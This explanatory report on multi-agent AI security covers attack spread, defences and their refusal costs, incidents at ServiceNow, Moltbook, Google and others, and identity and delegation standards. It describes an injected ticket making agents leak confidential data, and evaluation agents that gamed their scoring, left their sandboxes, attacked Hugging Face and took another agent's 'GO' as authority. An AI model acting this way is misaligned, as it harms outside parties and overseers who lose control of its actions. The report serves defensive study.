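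Hierarchy had no consistent effect either. An orchestrator that delegated browser work to one general executor completed 5 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 10 percent for a single agent. Splitting the executor into two specialists raised the figure to 38 percent. In the coding tasks, even one executor made the system less safe. Giving every agent the team's full history reduced harmful code from 20.6 to 15.0 percent in the mesh but increased it from 17.5 to 23.8 percent in the star.

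The choice of model often mattered more than any of this. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, regardless of how the roles were arranged.

Comparisons of network structures can also mislead when more than the connections differ. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) studies biased agents in teams of five. Its fully connected and mesh networks decide by majority vote, while one designated agent makes the final decision in its star, chain and cycle networks. If a mesh resists better in such a comparison, the vote may be the reason.

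### Identical and mixed models

Suppose two of the four agents in the earlier calculation run on a model that is immune to the attack. The expected number of new cases falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so the attack, which could grow before, now tends to die out. Mixing models helps less if the vulnerable agents talk mainly to each other, since the attack can still grow within their group.

The danger is clearest in populations of identical agents. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) reran an earlier attack, Agent Smith, in which a doctored image passes from agent to agent. Without a defence, the attack reached every agent, whichever of four small open models the population used.

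Agents in mixed teams can also correct each other. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer hard mathematics questions, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. The results below cover only questions that all the honest agents had initially answered correctly. In a team of three honest Llama-3.1-70B agents, at least one ended with a wrong answer 14 percent of the time. When one of the three argued for a wrong answer on the attacker's behalf, the figure rose to 31 percent. Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss-120b, a model from another family, lowered it to 6 percent.

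The improvement was smaller with GPT-4.1 agents. Diversity may not fully explain it, because the added model may have been better at mathematics. Adding a different model also helps only if the attacker doesn't control it. When the attacker controlled the gpt-oss agent, the Llama agents' final accuracy was 22 percent, compared with 42 percent in the all-Llama team.

### When colleagues help, and what suspicion costs

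The best protection against spread in *Mind Viruses* was a paragraph in an agent's instructions warning about self-propagating ideas. Agents with the warning were almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to evolve attacks against it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the hijacked one to remove the attack from its own file.

Agents with tasks to do also spread the attacks less than idle ones, mostly because a hijacked agent focused on its project files and did not mention the attack. Agents were more sceptical of messages that appeared to come from a social network. In the research that Wu and colleagues review, teams coped better with faulty members when agents challenged one another's outputs or an inspector reviewed their messages.

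But agents that distrust their colleagues may also refuse legitimate requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured both effects in simulated teams of seven agents, using five OpenAI models. An attacker controlled one agent and used it to send malicious instructions, which spread through several others. The researchers tried four defences. Two were general safety instructions, and the other two, which they called vaccines, gave the agents false memories of safely handling a malicious instruction.

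The defences reduced both the spread of the malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out, but they also tended to make the agents less willing to cooperate, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. In the invoice team, the checker might reject a genuine correction from the coordinator, or the payer might hold back a legitimate payment because the request looked unusual. A company that adds a warning to its agents' instructions should therefore count the legitimate requests the agents refuse as well as the attacks they stop.

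## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Most publicly reported security problems in the products that companies buy are flaws that researchers found before any known attacker used them. The best-documented harm came from an AI company's internal test, in which agents broke into another company's systems without any outside attacker.

News reports often mix three kinds of evidence. The first is actual harm, where somebody has lost data, money or control of a system. The second is a flaw in a shipped product, which puts customers at risk even if nobody exploits it. The third is a demonstration in which researchers attack a system they built themselves. This shows that an attack can work, but not that any particular company is vulnerable to it.

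### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

ServiceNow sells organisations software for handling support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents that work on those tickets. Aaron Costello, then a research chief at the security firm AppOmni, found that text in a ticket could make these agents take actions the ticket's author was not authorised to take. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November. The behaviour counts as a flaw in a shipped product, although ServiceNow considers it intended.

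Costello put two of ServiceNow's standard agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then logged in as a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and wrote a ticket whose description instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one. If the agent couldn't do that itself, it was to look for other agents that could.

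When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, the agents followed the instructions and copied the confidential text into a ticket that the attacker could open. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role.

Default settings made this possible. Agents on the same channel automatically join one team and become visible to their teammates. An orchestrator then searches the team for the most suitable agent for each task. A company can therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without deciding to.

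The agents also act with the privileges of the person who starts the conversation, even when they are reading text that someone else wrote. David C endorses a rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information. That rule would have stopped the leak if it had covered both agents, because the ticket's author could not open the confidential ticket.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were working as designed and clarified its documentation, which leaves customers to fix the problem. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each action by a powerful tool, and that companies split their agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. Smaller teams reduce what a hijacked agent can reach, though they don't prevent the hijacking.

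OpenClaw, the open-source framework in which Cai and colleagues demonstrated their inheritance attacks, had a related flaw. When one agent session sent a message to another, OpenClaw labeled the message as user input and did not record the real sender, according to CIRCL's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026). The receiving agent could therefore mistake another agent's message for an instruction from its user.

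OpenClaw's developers fixed this in February 2026 by labeling such messages as coming from another session. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that a label alone is weak protection, since a model may go by a text's style and ignore its label. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22455* also advises checking a message's origin in the software around the model. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists another OpenClaw flaw from a month later, which let sub-agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, steer sibling sessions outside it.

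### One chatbot opens the others in Google's Dialogflow CX

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care. In July 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed a flaw it named Rogue Agent. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), someone who compromised one chatbot could monitor its conversations, impersonate it and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same Google Cloud project.

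According to The Hacker News (2026), this flaw in a shipped product affected only chatbots to which developers had added their own Python code, and the attacker needed permission to edit one of them. A dishonest employee or a criminal using a developer's stolen account might have that permission. With it, the attacker could alter a key file, read live conversations and make the bots ask customers to re-enter their passwords.

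The boundary between separate agents in a project failed. An attacker didn't need the chatbots to exchange messages and didn't have to trick any model, so testing each chatbot for prompt injection would have missed the problem. In Yang and colleagues' terms, an attacker who began as a member could become an infrastructure attacker. If the invoice team had run on a platform with this weakness, someone with permission to edit the reader could have gained control of the payer.

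Google fixed the flaw, and both companies say they have seen no sign that anyone used it. That is limited reassurance, because Varonis also found that the change to the file did not appear in the logs, SecurityWeek reports.

### Moltbook leaves its database open

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and send each other private messages. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found a key to its database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Publishing such a key is normal with Moltbook's database service, as long as the site's owner also sets rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

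It contained login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. These were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief could have posted and sent messages as any agent on the site. Some private messages also contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

The ability to change posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one live post, was more dangerous for the agents than the leak. An attacker could have put instructions into a popular post that thousands of agents would read. Even if the attack failed on nearly all of them, it could still have hijacked some.

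Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register and had no way to distinguish an agent from a human using a script. One person could therefore have carried out a Sybil attack by registering enough agents to outvote everybody else.

Moltbook's maintainer closed the security holes in four rounds of repairs, within about three hours of Wiz's first message. The first two rounds stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables, but Wiz then found that anyone could still edit posts. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

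Wiz reports no malicious use, so this belongs with the flaws in shipped products. But Wiz found the key within minutes, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same mistake, so others may have too.

### A hired agent asks too many questions

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration in October 2025 of what a malicious outside agent can do. The researchers built both agents in the demonstration, so no customer was at risk.

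A financial assistant had access to a user's investment portfolio and could buy shares. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the assistant passed the request over A2A to a research assistant controlled by an attacker. A2A lets two agents exchange several messages about a task, so the research assistant could send other messages before it delivered the news.

In one version of the attack, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant revealed its own instructions, a list of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another version, the research assistant added instructions that made the financial assistant buy 10 shares the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

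This attack crossed the boundary between a company's own agent and one that belonged to somebody else. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself, so there was no vendor to issue a fix. It had not seen the attack in real use, and it considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

Unit 42 mainly recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. It also suggests ending a conversation that strays from the original request, and making agents prove their identity. Identity checks would keep out impostors but, as Unit 42 acknowledges, would not stop a trusted agent that an attacker has taken over.

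### OpenAI's test agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents undergoing an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face and harmed the company, which had no part in the test. The agents were not serving customers, and no outsider had injected a prompt or hijacked any of them.

The ExploitGym evaluation measures hacking ability. Each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and intended each to work alone, without internet access. But all the sandboxes could reach a shared service for installing software packages, which did not separate its users' activity. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began leaving messages.

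Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour during six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

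The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags but believed the scoring program would reject a flag obtained by cheating.

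Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions to copy. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

The agents also used the message board to coordinate their work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would teach the group something. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. This supports the view that the group amplified its members' existing tendency to cheat.

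OpenAI describes one agent that paused because the attack on Hugging Face went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. No agent on the board had the right to authorise an attack on another company. As in the invoice fraud, an agent treated a message as authoritative merely because a fellow agent had sent it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

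Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform or with the software it distributes. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected its evaluation to the attack only on 20 July, a day after one of its security alerts. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a package service outage in early July did not know how significant that was.

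Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some training and isolated its sandboxes more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in every training run and evaluation that involves tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

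It is unclear how far the incident applies to commercial products, because OpenAI ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards that its customers' systems have. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI was testing its own defences after the event, and it had used what it learned in the investigation to improve its monitors, so the second result may overstate their effectiveness.

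OpenAI had not connected these agents to one another, but it had connected all of them to the same service. Any company that wants to keep two agents apart therefore has to examine everything that both can write to and read. Even the invoice team's log could carry messages between agents if they were able to read it.

### How common are such failures?

These cases aren't enough to estimate how often incidents occur. That would also require knowing how many multi-agent systems are in use, how many have been attacked, and what share of attacks is noticed. Disclosure is largely voluntary, and the available reports are biased in more than one way.

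Companies have reasons to disclose little about incidents. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists a May 2026 incident in which Google's Gemini guessed passwords and reused other people's credentials. Google disclosed it only after journalists asked. First accounts may also be incomplete. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledged in September that incidents had gone further than the companies had first reported.

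Independent investigation helps but still depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say they noted anything important to their conclusions that it withheld. They also write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether a company's planned remedies address the causes.

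Security firms have the opposite incentive. AppOmni, Varonis, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks all sell defences, and AppOmni's article promotes a product for monitoring agents. PointGuard AI, which keeps the incident tracker, is also a vendor. Their findings can still be true. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that AppOmni described, and Google and Moltbook fixed the flaws that researchers had found. But a firm gains little by announcing that it found no flaws in a product, so a rise in published flaws may mean only that more people are looking.

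There is firmer evidence that criminals attack the platforms on which agents run. Forkast reports that in July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw, an ordinary mistake in checking permissions, let someone with an account run another user's workflows. Exploiting it did not require one agent to deceive another.

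The product flaws are a better guide to where a company should look first. At ServiceNow, OpenClaw, Google and Moltbook, the weakness was in settings or the software around the model, and nobody had to retrain a model to address it.

None of these cases is a documented theft in which a criminal hijacked one of a company's agents to reach another. This is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because the victim might not recognise one. In the invoice team's log, the fraud looks like an approved payment to a known supplier.

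## How does an agent prove who it is?

In many companies, an agent doesn't prove who it is. It logs in as an employee or uses a key that would work for anyone who stole it. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes such shortcuts as a familiar pattern in early deployments. The post draws on public comments and talks with companies, and gives no figures.

### Borrowed logins and copied keys

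Suppose a clerk lets the payer agent use the clerk's bank login. After the invoice fraud, the bank's records will show that the clerk sent £18,400 to a criminal. The clerk can truthfully blame the agent, but a clerk who had stolen the money could make the same claim, and the records would look the same in both cases. This arrangement lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, the ability to show who took an action even if that party denies it.

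The clerk's login also lets the paying agent do everything the clerk can do, perhaps including payroll, and the company can't block the agent without changing the clerk's password. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account has much the same problems, even if nobody gave it a password. NIST adds that an agent may ask for a password halfway through a task, using MCP's feature for asking users questions. MCP's documentation warns against using that feature for sensitive information.

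The other shortcut is a long-lived API key, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login. NIST notes that the key doesn't prove who is presenting it, usually gives access to the whole service, and is often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. If all four agents in the invoice team share one key, the bank's records show only that somebody with the key made a payment, who may have been the payer, the reader, or a stranger who found the key in an old log.

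NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Companies already have tools that do this for ordinary programs.

### How the checker and the payer authenticate each other

Suppose the checker has approved an invoice for £1,840 and has to tell the payer. A fake checker could approve any invoice, and a fake payer could collect confidential prices, so each needs proof of the other's identity. The steps below follow *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity.

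The checker starts up with no password. The company runs SPIRE, open-source software that implements a standard called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). SPIRE queries the operating system and the platform that launched the program for details such as which software image it runs and under which account. Engineers call this inspection attestation. If the details match what the company registered for the checker, SPIRE gives the program the checker's identity. A thief who copies the checker's code to another machine can't get that identity, because the copy fails the inspection. But an attacker who controls the checker's own platform may be able to supply false details and obtain a genuine identity.

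SPIRE then issues a certificate that ties the checker's name to a public key. The name consists of the company's trust domain (the area under one authority's control) and a path such as "agents/checker". The matching private key stays with the checker's software. The certificate expires soon, perhaps after an hour, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.

To pose as the checker, a thief needs the private key as well as the name and certificate, and can then do so until the certificate expires. Special hardware can make the key harder to copy. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to credentials, so that no prompt injection can make it reveal them. In the invoice team, the scaffolding would hold the key.

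Next, the two agents open a connection using mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, where usually only the website proves its identity. In the mutual version, both sides send their certificates and use their private keys to sign data from that connection. The payer's software verifies the checker's signature and checks that the certificate was issued by the company's authority, is still valid, and names the checker. The checker's software does the same for the payer. An eavesdropper can't read the encrypted traffic or reuse the signatures on another connection.

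Mutual TLS proves only who is at the other end of the connection, which may not be the checker. Many companies put a proxy between their programs, and the proxy ends one TLS connection and starts another. The payer then has to trust the proxy to identify who sent the approval, unless the request itself includes proof.

An access token can carry that proof. The company's authorisation server, which issues permissions under the OAuth standard, gives the checker a token that allows it to submit approvals to the payer. An ordinary bearer token would work for anyone who copied it from the proxy's logs. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) makes the token sender-constrained, so it works only for the holder of a particular key. The server writes a fingerprint of the checker's public key into the token. With every request, the checker's software sends a signed proof containing the request's address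 and method, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The payer's software checks that the key used to sign the proof matches the key fingerprint in the token.

A thief who steals only the token can no longer use it. A thief who copies both the token and the proof can use them only at the same address and for a short time. If the payer's software has already seen the proof's unique number and rejects repeats, the thief can't use them at all. But a DPoP proof doesn't cover the content of the request, so the dishonest supplier who broke into the message-carrying software could still swap the two verdicts if that software ended the TLS connections. Kasselman and colleagues describe another method, HTTP Message Signatures, that can also cover the content, so that any change to it breaks the signature.

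NIST says the essential parts of this are available today. These would have limited one of the failures at Moltbook. If each login token in Moltbook's open database had required a private key that stayed with the agent, a thief could not have used the tokens just by reading the database, but could still have edited posts.

### When the other agent belongs to another company

All of this works because one company controls both agents and the machines they run on. South (2025) identifies this as SPIFFE's limit in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. If the packaging supplier runs its own SPIRE, its certificates show only that a program passed the checks on the supplier's computers. The invoice company can't inspect those computers, and first has to know that the certificate comes from the supplier.

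Companies that already do business with each other can exchange public keys when they sign a contract. For agents with no prior contact, A2A offers the agent card, a public file that describes what an agent does and how to reach it. In A2A 1.0, the publisher may sign the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the publisher's software puts the card into a standard order and spacing, then signs it. The recipient's software fetches the publisher's public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the card.

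The signature can include the address where the key can be fetched. A criminal could therefore write and sign a card in the supplier's name and direct the recipient to the criminal's own key, and the signature would verify. The recipient needs a policy on which signers to accept, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* advises. Even a genuine card shows only who published it, and anyone can copy it because it is public, so the agent that sends a message must still prove that it holds the right key.

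The supplier's domain name, which the company may know from earlier dealings, could show whose key it is. Domain owners publish records in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and can sign them so that others can detect forgeries. In *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*, Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026) propose new kinds of DNS record for finding agents. They work at Verisign, which runs the .com registry. A criminal can still buy a domain name that looks like the supplier's, so the company has to start from the right name.

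*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a global registry that ties identities to security chips or USB keys whose secrets nobody can copy. Each device can support only one identity in a given part of the registry, so an attacker who wants a thousand identities there needs a thousand devices. At £25 each, devices for Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would have cost their owners £37.5 million. Agents without such hardware could still join at a lower level of trust, where one person could create as many as they liked.

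Decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, need no central issuer. An agent's owner creates a public key, a matching private key, and an identifier that leads to a document listing the public key. Others can then check that today's message comes from the same keyholder as last month's. But a criminal can create a DID too, so to confirm that one belongs to the packaging supplier, the company needs a signed statement, known as a verifiable credential, from someone it already trusts.

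Any of these methods could have stopped the original fraud if the company had accepted bank account changes only from the supplier's authenticated agent, because the criminal had the supplier's correspondence but not its private key.

### Which of these proposals are finished?

A2A's signed cards are part of a released specification, but much of the other work on identity between companies is still in draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Its drafts define names, certificates and signed requests for programs on different systems. They did not originally cover how one company finds another's keys. In July 2026, according to the IETF minutes, two participants proposed that each company publish its keys through a standard file.

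A newer group, described in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is working on how to find an agent's public details. A reviewer commenting on the group's charter noted that it leaves stable identifiers and trust management to others (IETF, 2026).

IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. The table gives the latest status found for each.

| Proposal | Status |
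|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues' framework for agents | WIMSE adopted it and replaced it with a group draft by September 2026 |
| WIMSE certificates and identity tokens | In last call, the group's final review, in July 2026 |
| WIMSE signed web requests | In last call in early September 2026 |
| WIMSE proof tokens, which resemble DPoP proofs | Version 02 in late August 2026 |
| WIMSE rules for mutual TLS | Close to last call in July 2026 |
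| WIMSE architecture and identifiers | Editors asked for last call in July 2026 |
| Seethiraju and colleagues' DNS records | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 7 December 2026 |
| Drake's registry | Individual draft; the April version's expiry date was 16 October 2026 |

An individual draft has no working group's endorsement, and anyone may submit one.

### Extending company systems or building new ones

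The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) argues for extending the identity systems that companies already use for staff and software, and warns against building a separate one just for agents. The coalition is an industry group, and contributors to the paper include employees of Google, Amazon and IBM. A company that adds agents to its existing directory can use the same tools to grant access, keep records and remove a compromised account. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the identity vendors Okta and Ping Identity, add that new protocols often duplicate older standards. NIST also leans toward extending existing systems.

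SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to a NIST consultation, argues for adding open-network tools. OAuth often requires a person to approve each new connection, which is impractical when agents deal with many outside organisations. SpruceID proposes giving each agent a digital wallet of signed credentials that any organisation could verify without contacting the issuer. Drake argues that existing identity systems assume a human or a human-run organisation behind every account, while some agents may have no responsible operator.

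Both camps have commercial interests. Okta and Ping Identity sell identity systems to companies, SpruceID sells credential software, and Drake's firm, 1id.com, appears in the draft as an issuer of agent identities.

SpruceID and the Coalition for Secure AI disagree less than they seem to. SpruceID wants credentials to complement OAuth and SPIFFE, and the Coalition accepts that companies can't register every outside agent in advance. The Coalition suggests checking signed credentials with each request and giving unknown agents very limited access, such as read-only. They disagree mainly about how much new infrastructure is needed for interactions between parties with no prior relationship.

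Extending the company's own system is clearly the better choice for the invoice team, since one company runs all four agents. It is probably also enough for established suppliers, whose keys the company can get through a contract or a known domain. South finds that existing methods work well within one organisation but leave large gaps between organisations, so the case for new systems is strongest when agents deal with strangers. But identity alone is least useful in those cases, because a valid key does not show that a stranger can be trusted.

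The plan to reuse old standards also has critics within the IETF. According to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work of Kasselman and colleagues but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", with no clear account of how they fit together. In July other participants disputed the work's premise that every agent is a workload. Consumers' agents are particularly difficult because a shop can't attest a program on a customer's laptop. NIST notes that the shop may not even be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a login.

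### When is it still the same agent?

Suppose the company replaces the checker's model on Monday, rewrites its instructions on Tuesday, and lets it accumulate memories all week. If the name "agents/checker" stays the same, nobody can tell from Friday's log which version approved an invoice. If the name changes with every update, the company has to keep rewriting its permissions, and the checker's record over time is hard to follow.

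The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each agent a stable identity and recording which versions of the code and model are behind it. For sensitive work, the company deploying the agent signs a list of the approved code and model, and software verifies that the running agent matches the list. This guards against an attacker who swaps the model while the agent keeps its credentials. This check is easiest when the company runs the model itself. If it rents the model over the internet, it usually can't inspect the model and has to rely on the version name the provider reports.

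Instructions can go on the signed list too, because they change only when somebody edits them. Memory is harder to include because it changes during normal work. If any change invalidated the identity, the checker would be shut down after its first invoice. But memory can alter behaviour as much as a new model can. An agent that carries AgentWorm in its files could have the same name, code and model as before.

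Some agents run for only seconds. Suppose the coordinator starts 50 temporary checkers at the end of the month, and each works for 20 seconds. If each receives a certificate that lasts an hour, a thief who steals a private key can use it long after the agent has stopped. NIST says credentials should be as short-lived as the agents that hold them. SpruceID separates a lasting identity, which identifies the responsible organisation, from permissions that expire with the task.

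The temporary checkers could also borrow the coordinator's identity. A proposal presented to WIMSE in July addresses this practice, which makes every request appear to come from the coordinator. The company then can't tell which checker approved a bad invoice, or cut off that checker without also cutting off the coordinator, so individual identities are better for the invoice team. The Coalition for Secure AI tells companies to eliminate shared accounts, but also describes a pattern in which a "crew" of collaborating agents shares one.

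Records also have to outlast the agents. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) reports an objection that WIMSE and OAuth credentials identify a program while it runs but don't name a durable owner. A year after the fraud, the log might show that temporary checker 37, an agent that existed for 20 seconds, approved the invoice. The company would need a separate record of which person or department was responsible for the agent.

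### A hijacked agent passes every check

Suppose the invoice team has all these protections and the criminal sends the same fraudulent email. SPIRE inspected the reader before the email arrived, and the email doesn't change the reader's code or model. The reader sends its misleading summary over mutual TLS with a valid certificate. The coordinator's payment request and the checker's approval each carry a sender-constrained token and a correct proof, so the payer sends the money.

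Hiding the private keys from the models prevents a hijacked model from revealing a key, but the scaffolding still uses the key to sign whatever requests the model makes. Short-lived certificates don't solve this problem, because SPIRE will keep renewing a hijacked agent's certificate as long as its program passes inspection.

Separate identities make the damage easier to investigate and contain. The company can reliably tell from the log that the reader wrote the summary and the coordinator changed the account number, and it can disable either one without stopping all the agents. SpruceID also argues that tightly limited permissions restrict what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent. But the coordinator needs permission to request payments, and authentication proves only that the coordinator made this request, not that the company wanted the payment.

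## How can agents delegate authority without widening it?

Authority usually reaches an agent in several steps, called a delegation chain. For example, a finance manager lets the coordinator pay suppliers, the coordinator asks the payer to settle one invoice, and the payer sends a request to the bank. Each link needs less authority than the one before, because the coordinator handles every invoice and the payer handles one at a time. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it.

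### One token for the whole chain

Suppose the invoice company's American branch runs its own team of agents. The coordinator may pay any supplier up to $50,000, and it delegates that authority to the payer as invoices arrive, most easily by passing on its own bearer token. The payer, whose task is to pay a $2,000 invoice, can then send $50,000 to any supplier. If the payer passes the token to a helper that formats bank references, the helper can do the same. Every agent that receives the token has the coordinator's full payment authority, so an attacker can target whichever one is easiest to fool.

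*AI Identity* (2026) argues that applying OAuth to agents unchanged pushes developers towards such shortcuts. Sender-constrained tokens would stop the payer from using the coordinator's token. The payer would then need its own token, and something would have to determine what that token allows.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard since 2020, has the authorisation server make that decision. An agent sends the server an existing token and asks for a new one. The request can name the service that will receive the new token, the agent that will act, and the permissions the agent wants, called the scope.

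*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the payer's new token names only the manager, so the bank can't tell that an agent is involved. In delegation, the token names the manager as the person represented and the payer as the current actor, and it can also list earlier actors, such as the coordinator.

The standard calls the earlier actors in that list "informational only" and tells the bank to ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. It also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may ask for, and get, more authority than an earlier agent in the chain held. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) distinguishes recording a delegation chain from attenuating it.

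The record may also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned note of February 2026, describes how a dishonest agent could combine tokens from two unrelated chains and get the server to sign a history that never happened. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent sign its own step. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to describe such actors across OAuth's token types. Both are individual drafts. A reliable history would help the company investigate a fraud, but it wouldn't limit what the payer can do.

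A company can still get attenuation from Token Exchange by configuring its server to refuse any request that would widen authority. South considers the method suited to systems where one central server manages all the agents.

### Fixing the details of one transaction

Even with narrow permissions, an agent in the middle of a chain can change the details of a request. To address this, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) has a dedicated service issue a signed token when a task begins. The token states who the task is for, its purpose and the details that must stay the same. In the paper's example, those details specify an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. Each program checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged.

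For the invoice team, the token could fix the invoice number, the supplier and the amount. If an agent changed $1,840 to $18,400, its request would not match the token, and the payer's software could refuse it. But if the service issued the token for a fraudulent invoice, the agents would pass on the fraudulent details unchanged, and this check would not catch them.

A transaction token lasts minutes at most and works only within one company's trust domain. A service can't obtain one with a broader scope than the token it received. But every agent in the chain holds the same transaction token, so authority doesn't shrink unless an agent requests a narrower replacement. A thief can also reuse a copied token until it expires, unless the receiving programs record past transactions and check against them.

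The proposal by Tulshibagwale and colleagues is still a draft. Their working group has agreed to it and planned to submit the text for final approval in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft, would add the names of the acting agent and of the person or system that started it.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

A capability token carries a specific permission, so a service can decide from the token what its holder may do. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token whose permission any holder can narrow without contacting a server.

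Macaroons are tokens signed with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short signature. Nobody can work out the key from the signature. The service that will accept the token chooses a secret and an identifier. The first signature is HMAC(secret, identifier), and each later one is HMAC(previous signature, new restriction). The token contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the last signature.

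In the American branch, the payment service makes a token for the coordinator. At 10:00 the coordinator narrows it so that the payer can use it only to pay supplier 114, up to $2,000, for the next ten minutes.

| Added by | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | identifier A71 | s₀ = HMAC(secret, "A71") |
| Payment service | amount ≤ $50,000 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ $50,000") |
| Coordinator | supplier = 114 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "supplier = 114") |
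| Coordinator | amount ≤ $2,000 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount ≤ $2,000") |
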